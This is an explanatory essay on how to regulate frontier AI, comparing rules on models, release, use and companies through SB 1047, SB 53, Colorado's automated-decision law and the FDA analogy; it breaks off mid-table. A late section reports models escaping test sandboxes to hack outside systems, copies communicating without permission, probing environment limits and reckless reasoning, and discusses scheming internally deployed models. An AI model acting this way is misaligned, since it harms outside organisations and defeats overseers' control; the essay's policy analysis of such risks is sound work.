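# Regulating How Frontier AI Is Deployed and Used, and the Case for an FDA-Style Agency

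## What can a law on AI regulate: the model, its release, its use or the company?

Frontier AI regulation means existing and proposed laws about the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, known as frontier models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models are awkward to regulate because a single one can do many different tasks, such as drafting a contract, debugging a program, marking an essay and explaining a blood test. The company that trains a model is its developer, and a business, hospital or government office that uses the model in its work is a deployer.

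A legislature that wants to prevent harm from frontier AI models has to choose what to regulate. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) treat the choice between regulating models and regulating their uses as central to frontier AI policy, and argue for a third option, regulating the companies. A fourth option is to regulate release, when a developer makes a model available to others.

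Suppose a developer releases a new general-purpose model. A recruiter at a retail chain in Denver uses it to rank job applicants, and an intruder uses it to find a security hole in a logistics company's network and gets in. What the law can do for the applicants and the logistics company depends a great deal on whether it regulates the model, its release, its use or the company that developed it.

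### From training to use

A model starts as a training run. The developer feeds an enormous quantity of text and other data through a neural network, and software adjusts the network's numerical parameters, called weights, until the network predicts the data well. Further training shapes how the model answers people. A law can apply even at this stage, before anyone outside the company has used the model. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a bill that never took effect, would have imposed duties at nearly every stage (the policy archive AGORA keeps the text). Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a protocol for testing whether it could cause a catastrophe.

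A law can also regulate internal deployment, the developer's use of its own model inside the company. Staff may use a model to write code or run experiments well before any customer gets it. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. A rule that begins at release doesn't cover these uses. SB 1047 would have covered them, because a second set of duties applied before the developer used the model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. The developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat its tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards.

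Release can mean several things. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) contrasts Google's Gopher, which stayed fully closed, OpenAI's GPT-4, which customers use through the company's servers, and Meta's Llama 3.3, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for abuse, tighten safeguards and close accounts. It can't do any of this with copies that other people have downloaded, so most of what a legislature might ask of the developer of an open-weight model has to happen before release.

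A model usually passes through several companies before it reaches consumers, as *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes. One firm fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further on its own data), another builds it into recruiting software, and a retail chain buys and uses the software. A bill has to specify which of them it binds. Lawmakers can also wait until something goes wrong and act then. SB 1047 included some of this. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to California's attorney general, who could have sued over violations that caused harm or threatened public safety.

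### Four kinds of rule

The four options differ in what triggers a rule and who must comply with it. The examples below include SB 1047 and a law governing automated decisions about people, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Kind of rule | What sets it off | Who has to comply | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | A property of the model, usually the computing power that went into training it | The developer | SB 1047: over 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, at a cost above $100 million |
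| Gate at release | The developer's plan to make the model available | The developer | A licence or approval before launch |
| Use-based | The purpose for which someone uses AI | Everyone who uses AI for that purpose, and sometimes their suppliers | Colorado's law on decisions in hiring, lending, housing, insurance and similar fields |
| Entity-based | A property of the company | The company, across its risky activities | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause: over $1 billion a year spent on general-purpose AI research |

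Rules on the deployment of AI work very differently from rules on its use. A requirement that must be met before release binds the developer once for each model. Any benefit it brings comes at that point, and nobody downstream has to think about it. A rule on use binds every person and organisation that uses AI for the purpose in question, for as long as they do so and whichever model they choose. It can therefore bind many more parties. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten companies at the American frontier. Colorado's law has no exemption for small organisations and also covers nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*, so it reaches any employer there that lets an AI tool influence its hiring.

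The names in the table describe what triggers a rule, but the resulting duties can apply to something else. SB 1047 had a model-based trigger, but it also protected whistleblowers, which is a rule about how a company behaves. A law can also use more than one trigger. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025 and summarised in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses two. According to the website PolicyRisk, it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a "large" frontier developer as one with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Large developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. Every frontier developer must publish a report before deploying a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That duty arises at release, but it only requires disclosure, and the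 developer doesn't need permission to deploy. Such mixtures are common, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI policy, calls regulation at several stages of a product's life the default in many fields.

When a rule applies is a separate question from what it regulates. A before-the-fact rule sets conditions that someone must meet before starting an activity, as a driving licence does. An after-the-fact rule penalises harm once it has happened, as a lawsuit over a crash does. Dean Ball, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), warns that many use-based regimes in practice impose their duties in advance. Texas's HB 1709, a use-based bill that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise, would have required companies to produce risk management plans and impact assessments whether or not anyone had been harmed.

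### Who owes what to whom

Under a model-based law like SB 1047, the developer of the model in Denver must have a safety protocol, undergo a yearly outside audit and take reasonable care. The rejected applicants get nothing from such a law, because the bill concerned only critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The logistics company probably gets nothing either, because its $2 million loss from a break-in is far below that threshold. For harms that do qualify, the attorney general would bring the case, and the penalty for a first violation could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. The retail chain has no duties under such a law.

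A law can require a developer to submit its test results to a regulator and wait for approval before releasing a model. If the tests show that the model is too good at exploiting software flaws, the regulator can refuse release or insist on safeguards, which gives the logistics company some protection without it having to do anything. The applicants gain protection only if someone thought to test how the model ranks CVs before it was released. SB 1047 did not require a regulator's approval. It would have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it in-house, if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it left that judgement to the developer.

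Under Colorado's law, the retail chain has to tell applicants that it is using an automated tool before the tool influences the decision. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the tool's part in it. The applicant can then ask how to correct wrong personal data, and can ask for a review by a person with authority to overturn the result, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The attorney general enforces the law, and applicants cannot sue under it. It applies from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cautions that a court challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it.

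In Colorado, the developer owes its duties to the employer, not to the applicant. It must supply a statement of intended and known harmful uses, the categories of training data, the tool's limitations, and instructions for human review. These duties apply only if somebody marketed, configured or licensed the tool for decisions of this kind. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026), general-purpose language models fall outside the law where nobody has configured or marketed them for such decisions and the terms of use forbid such use. So if the recruiter pasted CVs into an ordinary chatbot, against its terms, the developer would probably owe nothing. The retail chain has a weaker claim to the exemption, which also requires that no person intended the tool for such a decision, because the recruiter plainly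 did.

It also takes some work to identify the regulated use. Brookings' *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general-purpose AI* (2024) lists ways one model can enter a single hiring process: rating applications, summarising interviewers' notes, helping candidates with cover letters and helping former colleagues with references. Colorado's law covers a ranking that affects who gets the job, but not a tool used solely to summarise material for human review. The retail chain's duties can therefore depend on what the recruiter asks the model to do.

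Under use-based law, breaking into a network is a crime whatever tool the intruder used. The intruder is held responsible afterwards, if the police can find them, but the model's developer is not held responsible under that rule. Ball gives the example of fraud. If people use AI agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, the authorities have 10,000 cases to pursue, and the model's developer may face no consequences.

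An entity-based law would cover the developer because of how much it spends, even before the recruiter or the intruder had done anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the exact duties open, but they have in mind matters such as how a company guards its technical secrets, watches for sabotage by insiders and monitors its internal deployments. A legislature could also require the developer to show how it detects customers who use its models for break-ins, which would help the logistics company somewhat. The law would again do little for the applicants, and the retail chain would have no duties under it unless it took up AI research on a very large scale.

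### Why an FDA-style agency fits none of these neatly

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs at release, by deciding whether a new drug may go on sale. Its rules apply to individual products, and Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast them with banking rules, many of which depend on the size of the firm. The FDA also judges a drug for its intended use, the purpose for which the maker offers it. A company seeks approval for a drug as a treatment for a particular condition, and its evidence has to relate to that condition.

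It is hard to define what an agency would be approving in a general-purpose model. If a developer submitted its model for ranking job applicants, the agency could test it on that task. But no developer would submit a model for breaking into logistics companies, so an agency that judged only the stated uses would miss that kind of misuse. Trying to judge everything the model could do would be a much more open-ended job than reviewing a drug for one disease.

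### From the 2023 Senate hearing to the veto of SB 1047

A Senate subcommittee heard three witnesses discuss the idea of such an agency on 16 May 2023 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted models to pass tests before deployment. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry, wanted a safety review "like we use with the FDA" before widespread deployment, and afterwards a monitoring agency with the power to recall products. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both. She favoured governing AI in specific use cases, "not regulating the technology itself", and building on existing regulators. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that this would be enough, because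 the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and she did not know how a rule on uses would separate the two. She also could not see how a licensing scheme would work.

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, addressed Altman's concern with the most powerful models but did not require a licence. It passed the State Assembly by 41 votes to 9 on 28 August, Engadget reported in *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones, and that the bill did not take into account whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments". He wrote that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is close to Montgomery's position. It is a fairer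 complaint about how the bill chose which models to cover than about the duties it imposed, because those duties fell on developers and the operators of large computing clusters, not on a shop that used a covered model for some basic function. Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A year after the veto, the state enacted SB 53, which still defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it.

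## Why might rules on deployment and use be easier to write and enforce?

Montgomery and Newsom both preferred rules on how people use AI. People who share that preference usually say that such rules are more tractable, which can mean three things. A rule can be easier to write, if lawmakers can state clearly what it covers and requires. It can be easier to enforce, if the authorities can find violators and act against them. And it can be easier to pass, which in the United States includes surviving a lawsuit. A rule that is easy in one of these ways may be hard in another. A law against using AI to commit fraud would take a sentence to write, and few legislators would oppose it, but fraudsters working abroad would be as hard to catch as they are now.

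The argument for regulating deployment and use is that a model harms nobody until someone uses it, and only then can anyone say what went wrong. Existing law already covers many of those uses. Regulators can easily find employers, hospitals and banks, while anyone who has a model's weights can copy them and take them to another country. Rules on models have mostly relied on the computing power used in training, which is a poor guide to danger, and a rule that requires permission to publish a model may violate the First Amendment. Much of this argument is right, but requiring approval before release is also a rule on deployment, and most of these points count against it too.

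### Harm depends on the setting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of the first step in 2024, in *AI safety is not a model property*, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker emails someone to get them to open a harmful link or file. The email might be an ordinary office message saying that a project deadline is close and the details are attached. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Homework raises the same problem, because the model has no information about whether the essay it is writing is somebody's assignment.

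The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued in April 2024 that the creator of a model can't ensure that nobody does harm with it, any more than the developer of a web browser or a word processor can. He wanted rules on applications in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has a rule of this kind. It bans fake product reviews without pursuing the makers of the models that write them. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* argues that this is the right choice because a model can't tell a real customer who wants help with a review from a spammer.

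A rule on use is easier to write in one respect, because lawmakers can name the wrong, such as a fake review or a discriminatory rejection, without having to predict which features of a model will lead to it. It can also be easier to enforce if one organisation is answerable for the whole decision. Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, proposed a way to do this when the European Union was drafting its AI Act. Any developer selling a model for hiring, medicine or another high-risk purpose would have to hand over the model itself, with documentation of its data and training. The buyer could then test it thoroughly and take on full legal responsibility. Engler admitted that this would do nothing about deliberate misuse and would probably make it slightly worse by putting more copies into circulation, which is a serious drawback for a frontier model.

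The same reasoning counts against requiring approval before release. If harm depends on the setting, a test before launch can't establish that a model is safe everywhere it might be used. An article in Fortune (2026) adds that when regulators certify a system, they can't predict what it will do with tools that don't exist yet, and argues for continuous evaluation in the real world instead.

Narayanan and Kapoor still think testing is useful. They want outside testers to find out what attackers could achieve with the newest models, so that defenders get early warning. They don't trust developers to do this well, because a developer that discovers its model is good at hacking has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a hacking tool. They would also require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor for misuse and report it. A host can review hundreds of queries from one account,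 which gives it far more information than a model gets from a single request. This requirement would be a continuing rule on deployment, but it wouldn't delay a launch or depend on the customer's purpose.

How far the argument goes depends on the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose between the two. Biological weapons are a harder case than phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that information about pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard part was the laboratory work. A model that could guide a novice through that work would undercut their answer, and a test before release might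 detect the ability.

The variety of uses also makes them hard to regulate. A witness told Canada's parliament (openparliament.ca) that nobody can count all the applications of a tool like ChatGPT, and compared regulating them one by one to whac-a-mole. Lawmakers can write a short list of uses, which leaves out the rest, or a broad definition. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* warns that they often choose the broad definition, and a rule that sounds friendlier to business then covers much more of the economy.

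### Existing law already punishes many harms

The version of the argument that requires the least new legislation is that most of the necessary rules already exist. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, points out that a person who kills with a hammer is guilty of murder, and that no special body of law governs how hammers are made. Similarly, someone who uses AI to commit fraud or violate civil rights is liable under laws that never mention AI. He writes that Congress didn't regulate the internet's basic protocols either, and left the law to deal with the people and companies that used them unlawfully. He published the piece for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in technology startups and would gain if AI developers had fewer duties. The firm's interest is a reason to check which facts he leaves out, though not to reject his argument.

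Rules on use are easier to pass, most clearly because legislatures have already passed many of them. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* gives the example of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which predates the wide use of algorithms in medicine and still governs how AI tools handle patient data. Enforcing a law like that requires neither a new definition of AI nor another vote by legislators.

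Perault's history is selective when he says that governments have long regulated technology by how people use it, not by how companies make it. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design before anyone manufactures copies of it, and nuclear reactors need a construction permit as well as an operating licence. Hammers and internet protocols are good comparisons only for someone who already thinks AI is more like them than like aircraft or reactors.

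His claim about startups also needs qualifying. Complicated duties burden a small company more than a large one, but how much of a problem this is depends on what the law covers. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few startups can afford. But a startup that sells hiring software would have duties under Colorado's law on automated decisions.

Perault concedes that enforcement may require technical training for prosecutors and help for agencies to coordinate. Training won't help much if the authorities can't find the culprit or the culprit can't pay for the damage, and both may be true of the person who broke into the logistics company.

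This argument is also in tension with new use-based laws. If existing civil rights law deals adequately with a biased hiring tool, Colorado had little need to add notices, explanations and human review. Perault leaves room for new laws where evidence shows a risk and the benefits exceed the costs, but he mainly wants better enforcement of existing ones. His argument supports use-based law that is enforced after the fact. It does not support requiring approval before release, and it gives little support to the paperwork that many use-based bills would require in advance.

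### Nobody can recall a copied model

*Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, a February 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum, bases much of its case on the fact that nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them. It therefore sorts uses of AI into tiers and proposes enforcing rules where AI products are distributed and sold, such as through app stores, cloud companies and payment firms.

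If a company that sells an app for ranking job applicants ignores the rules for that tier, a regulator could order the app store to remove the app, the cloud company to stop running it, or the payment firm to stop processing its sales. The regulator wouldn't need to know which model the app contains or where that model's developer is based. There are also far fewer large cloud and payment companies than apps, so a regulator has fewer parties to deal with.

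Enforcing rules through app stores, payment firms and cloud companies would work well for commercial uses but much less well for criminal ones. An intruder who runs a downloaded model on their own computers needs no app store and takes no payments that a payment firm could block. If they rent computing power from a cloud company, the company might notice the attack, but only if it monitors what its customers do.

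Copying also limits what a gate can achieve, because a similar model may soon be available from a developer outside the regulator's reach. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity. If an American agency blocks the release of a closed model because it is too good at breaking into networks, the refusal might protect the logistics company for about half a year, based on Epoch's estimate. That protection would be temporary, but it may last long enough to fix a lot of software.

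ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that foreign developers might not keep their pace while American ones waited, as the comparison assumes they would. It puts China six to seven months behind the United States, and estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow American work. One way they follow it is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American companies held new models back for another six months, their Chinese competitors would have to wait longer for fresh models to learn from, and the gap might stay about the same. This depends on how much Chinese developers rely on released products, because they also learn from published research, and spies can steal a company's secrets before it releases anything.

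Nobody can recall published weights, so rules on use and commercial distribution are most of the remaining ways to regulate models that are already public. The same fact is a reason to check a model before its developer publishes it.

### Why training compute is a poor trigger

Legislatures that regulate models have mostly used a compute threshold to decide which ones to cover, such as the 10^26 training operations in SB 1047 and SB 53. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research had found models above this threshold especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

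The proxy began to fail almost at once. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI trained it to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and software rewards the successful ones. Such a model does better on many tasks if it gets more computing power while it answers, and a count of training operations leaves that power out. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects.

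Counting the operations is also difficult. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved point, and a law has to specify whether the repeated work counts. It also has to specify whether to count the computation used to produce artificial training data and to run experiments that failed to improve the model. If a model continues to learn after release, all of its later use might count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a case in which a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. Each question has several reasonable answers, so two states with the same nominal threshold could cover different models. A developer would also have good reason to count computation in a way that kept a model just under the threshold.

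Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave a much more direct demonstration in December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on its models' training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier. The count includes reinforcement learning as well as the earlier stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that the largest Claude models could still have used more than 10^26 operations, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

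Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report before deploying a frontier model, but a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations doesn't meet that definition, however capable it is. Anthropic may well still have duties as a company, because a developer with even one model above that threshold has them. A developer with no models above the threshold wouldn't be a frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

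Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish has also said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He said the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation. Since June the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers. That would cover more models now, but it may also become outdated, because McCandlish expects AI to take over more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress without larger training runs. Many proposals for international agreements have the same problem because they depend on monitoring large computing clusters, as backslashN observes.

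Other technical measures have trouble too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so that a lower figure is better. Kaplan set this measure against a score for the finished models' capabilities. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

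| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but their scores are 15.5 points apart.

A rule on use is easier to write because it needs no such number. But it needs other definitions, such as what counts as a hiring decision, which can be just as contentious. The failure of compute thresholds is also a weak argument against a gate, because an agency could decide which models to examine by the size of the developer, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest for their own proposal, and then judge each model by testing it. Kaplan's preferred measures include capability tests after training, resident outside auditors and a waiting period before a developer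 uses a new model internally to build its successor, none of which regulates what customers do.

### Free speech and the power to license

The legal argument starts from the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before it occurs. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing his encryption program, and a federal court agreed that its source code, the text programmers write, was speech. If code is speech, a law that requires developers to get a licence before publishing a model looks like a prior restraint.

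Mark and Scher (2025) give the fullest reply in *Governing AI R&D*. They work for organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI and favour approval before release, so, like a16z, they take a side in this debate. They argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train and run a model, because people read and discuss them, but probably doesn't protect the weights, which are a vast list of numbers that instruct a machine. The appeal judges in Bernstein's case distinguished source code from object code, the version of a program that only a computer reads, and Mark and Scher think weights resemble object code. In their view, the First Amendment also protects what a model writes as the speech of the person using it, though the model itself has no speech rights.

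The distinction is plausible but unsettled. The government dropped Bernstein's case before it reached the Supreme Court, so the rulings don't bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Mark and Scher themselves advise lawmakers to plan for a high level of protection.

Even then, they argue, a licensing system could survive. Courts have accepted licences that affect speech if the standards are clear, the decision is prompt, a judge can review it, and the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. The legal standard would depend on what the agency tested. If its rules ignored the subject matter of what a model writes, the government would have to show that they were substantially related to an important interest. A test for instructions on making biological weapons is about subject matter, so a court might apply strict scrutiny, which requires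 a rule to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

Governments seldom pass that test. Mark and Scher's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without proving that an attack was imminent. They think the comparison works for AI that helps people make biological weapons, but less well for a model escaping human control, which some judges may find too speculative. A law that made AI research secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

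So the free-speech argument makes a gate riskier to enact, especially for open-weight models, but doesn't rule one out. It also gives rules on use only a partial advantage, because some of them regulate speech too. Requiring a retail chain to explain why it rejected a job applicant mainly regulates how an employer treats people, but banning the use of AI to spread political falsehoods regulates speech. Mark and Scher note that no court has treated misinformation as a sufficient reason to restrict speech.

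Another obstacle is that a federal agency may not have the authority to create a licensing system without new legislation. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of their powers. Mark and Scher have no doubt that the major questions doctrine would apply to the approval of frontier models, because private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024.

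They concluded in 2025 that no existing agency had the necessary authority. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes standards but can't enforce them. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on, helps the government secure supplies for national defence. It might support a duty to report large training runs, but probably not a power to block a release. The FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration, however, can already regulate AI in medical devices and aircraft, which gives rules on use a real advantage at the federal level. The doctrine limits federal agencies, so state legislatures don't face the same obstacle.

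An agency with a clear mandate would still be slow. A significant federal rule can spend up to 90 days in review at the White House budget office, 30 to 60 days in public comment (180 for a complex rule), and up to 90 more in a final review. That adds up to seven months to a year, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Raschka puts the gap between closed and open-weight models at three months. Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps, and Mark and Scher think it should. New federal rules on use would go through the same process, but a rule about hiring or medical devices doesn't go out of date whenever a developer finds a better way to train a model.

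### Protection that doesn't depend on finding the culprit

If neither a gate nor a use rule can reliably stop a determined attacker with a downloaded model, some effort has to go into limiting the damage attacks do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call this resilience in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They describe it as the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks and say it "must become central". They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on training models to behave safely or on keeping them from people who would misuse them.

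To take a modest example, email filters block phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them, and nobody has to identify the model or decide what its developer should have foreseen. For the logistics company, resilience would mean fixing its software faster and being able to restore its systems after a break-in. Rules for resilience are easier to write than rules for models or uses, since a network security standard doesn't need to mention AI.

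Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the few parties who bear the costs of a more robust system invest too little in it, because everyone shares the benefits. He suggests following nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness by using advance commitments, shared protocols and standing bodies to coordinate a response. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledged in 2024 that defences outside the model place a heavy burden on the rest of society.

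Requiring approval before release could also help with resilience, which is often presented as an alternative to controls on models. Defenders need to know what attackers will soon be able to do, and testing models before release is one way to find out. If an agency learned that a new model could break into a common type of logistics software, even a three-month delay would give the software's makers time to repair it.

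## Which dangers do rules on use miss, and would rules on companies catch them?

Testing a model before release carries its own risks. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. No customers were involved, and some of the models weren't meant for customers. These break-ins are the best evidence so far for the main objection to relying on rules about use, which is that some dangers arise before a model has any outside user, or in a form the user can't see.

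### Break-ins during testing

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards and put them in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company didn't intend to release, and the break-in didn't improve the models' scores. One team at OpenAI had noticed some of the warning signs in late May, but those handling a related security problem in early July didn't grasp their significance. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected it to its own models four days later.

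Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests. It disclosed three cases on 30 July and a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Each time, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. An unreleased research model stopped its attack after working out that the target was real, but it continued in most of Anthropic's re-runs. The fourth case happened in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

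Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a security flaw at another company during testing. Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular, a firm that tests models for developers (Gold, CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Irregular also ran the tests in May in which Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*). Google confirmed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Google said that Gemini had stopped itself each time, and that the company had not needed to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026).

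Colorado's law on automated decisions wouldn't apply to any of this, because none of it involved decisions about hiring or insurance. A requirement for approval before release wouldn't have covered OpenAI's research model either, because OpenAI had no plan to release it. An approval agency would need more hacking tests of this kind, so it would have to regulate how developers run them. SB 1047 would have required some precautions before training if the models were large enough to be covered, but its duties on later use exempted evaluation.

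California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 come closest by requiring frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that OpenAI may not have had to report even the Hugging Face break-in. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the break-in may meet some of these conditions but doubt that it meets them all, especially the one about catastrophe. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes further, reporting that the California law expressly excludes the kind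 of test OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception and OpenAI was testing for hacking.

### Tendencies that form in training

Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that the most worrying risks, such as a model that deceives people, would probably arise during training. Users have little ability to detect such a tendency and may be its victims, so it makes no sense to hold them responsible if, for example, the model blackmails them.

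At the time, the evidence came mostly from laboratory experiments, and Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledged that people disputed what those experiments meant. The 2026 investigations are more informative. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to its research model and found that, as training went on, copies of the model communicated without permission more often. The copies also probed the limits of their environment more often, which the training reinforced. Anthropic found that its own models tended toward biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue a task, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish it.

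The retail chain in Denver couldn't have looked for either tendency in the hiring software it bought. Anthropic audits its models before release, but it didn't find the tendencies at this severity either. It has since built a simulated exercise based on the break-ins, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic could not find a single root cause in the model's training. So a law could require developers to search for harmful tendencies, but it couldn't guarantee that they would find them.

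Anthropic also thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything, and its released products have safeguards that the tests lacked. If that's right, the greatest danger from such tendencies is, for now, inside the companies that develop the models.

### Models at work inside the company

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would first be used inside the companies that build them, and that some might never be released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how such a system can differ from the version that customers get. It may not be trained to refuse harmful requests, and it may be able to change the company's code, start training runs and direct other models.

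The most valuable use of a model inside the company that built it is AI research. If a model with a harmful tendency helps to train its successor, or to write the software that monitors it, that tendency may spread to systems that look unrelated. Stix and colleagues worry most about a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and that gains access to more and more resources through its research. Customers, journalists and competitors can notice faults in a product that a company sells, but they can't see a model that only its developer uses.

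Some laws do try to cover internal use. Kwon and Casper compared four frameworks as they stood in January 2026:

| Framework | Does it cover internal use? | What the regulator gets |
|---|---|---|
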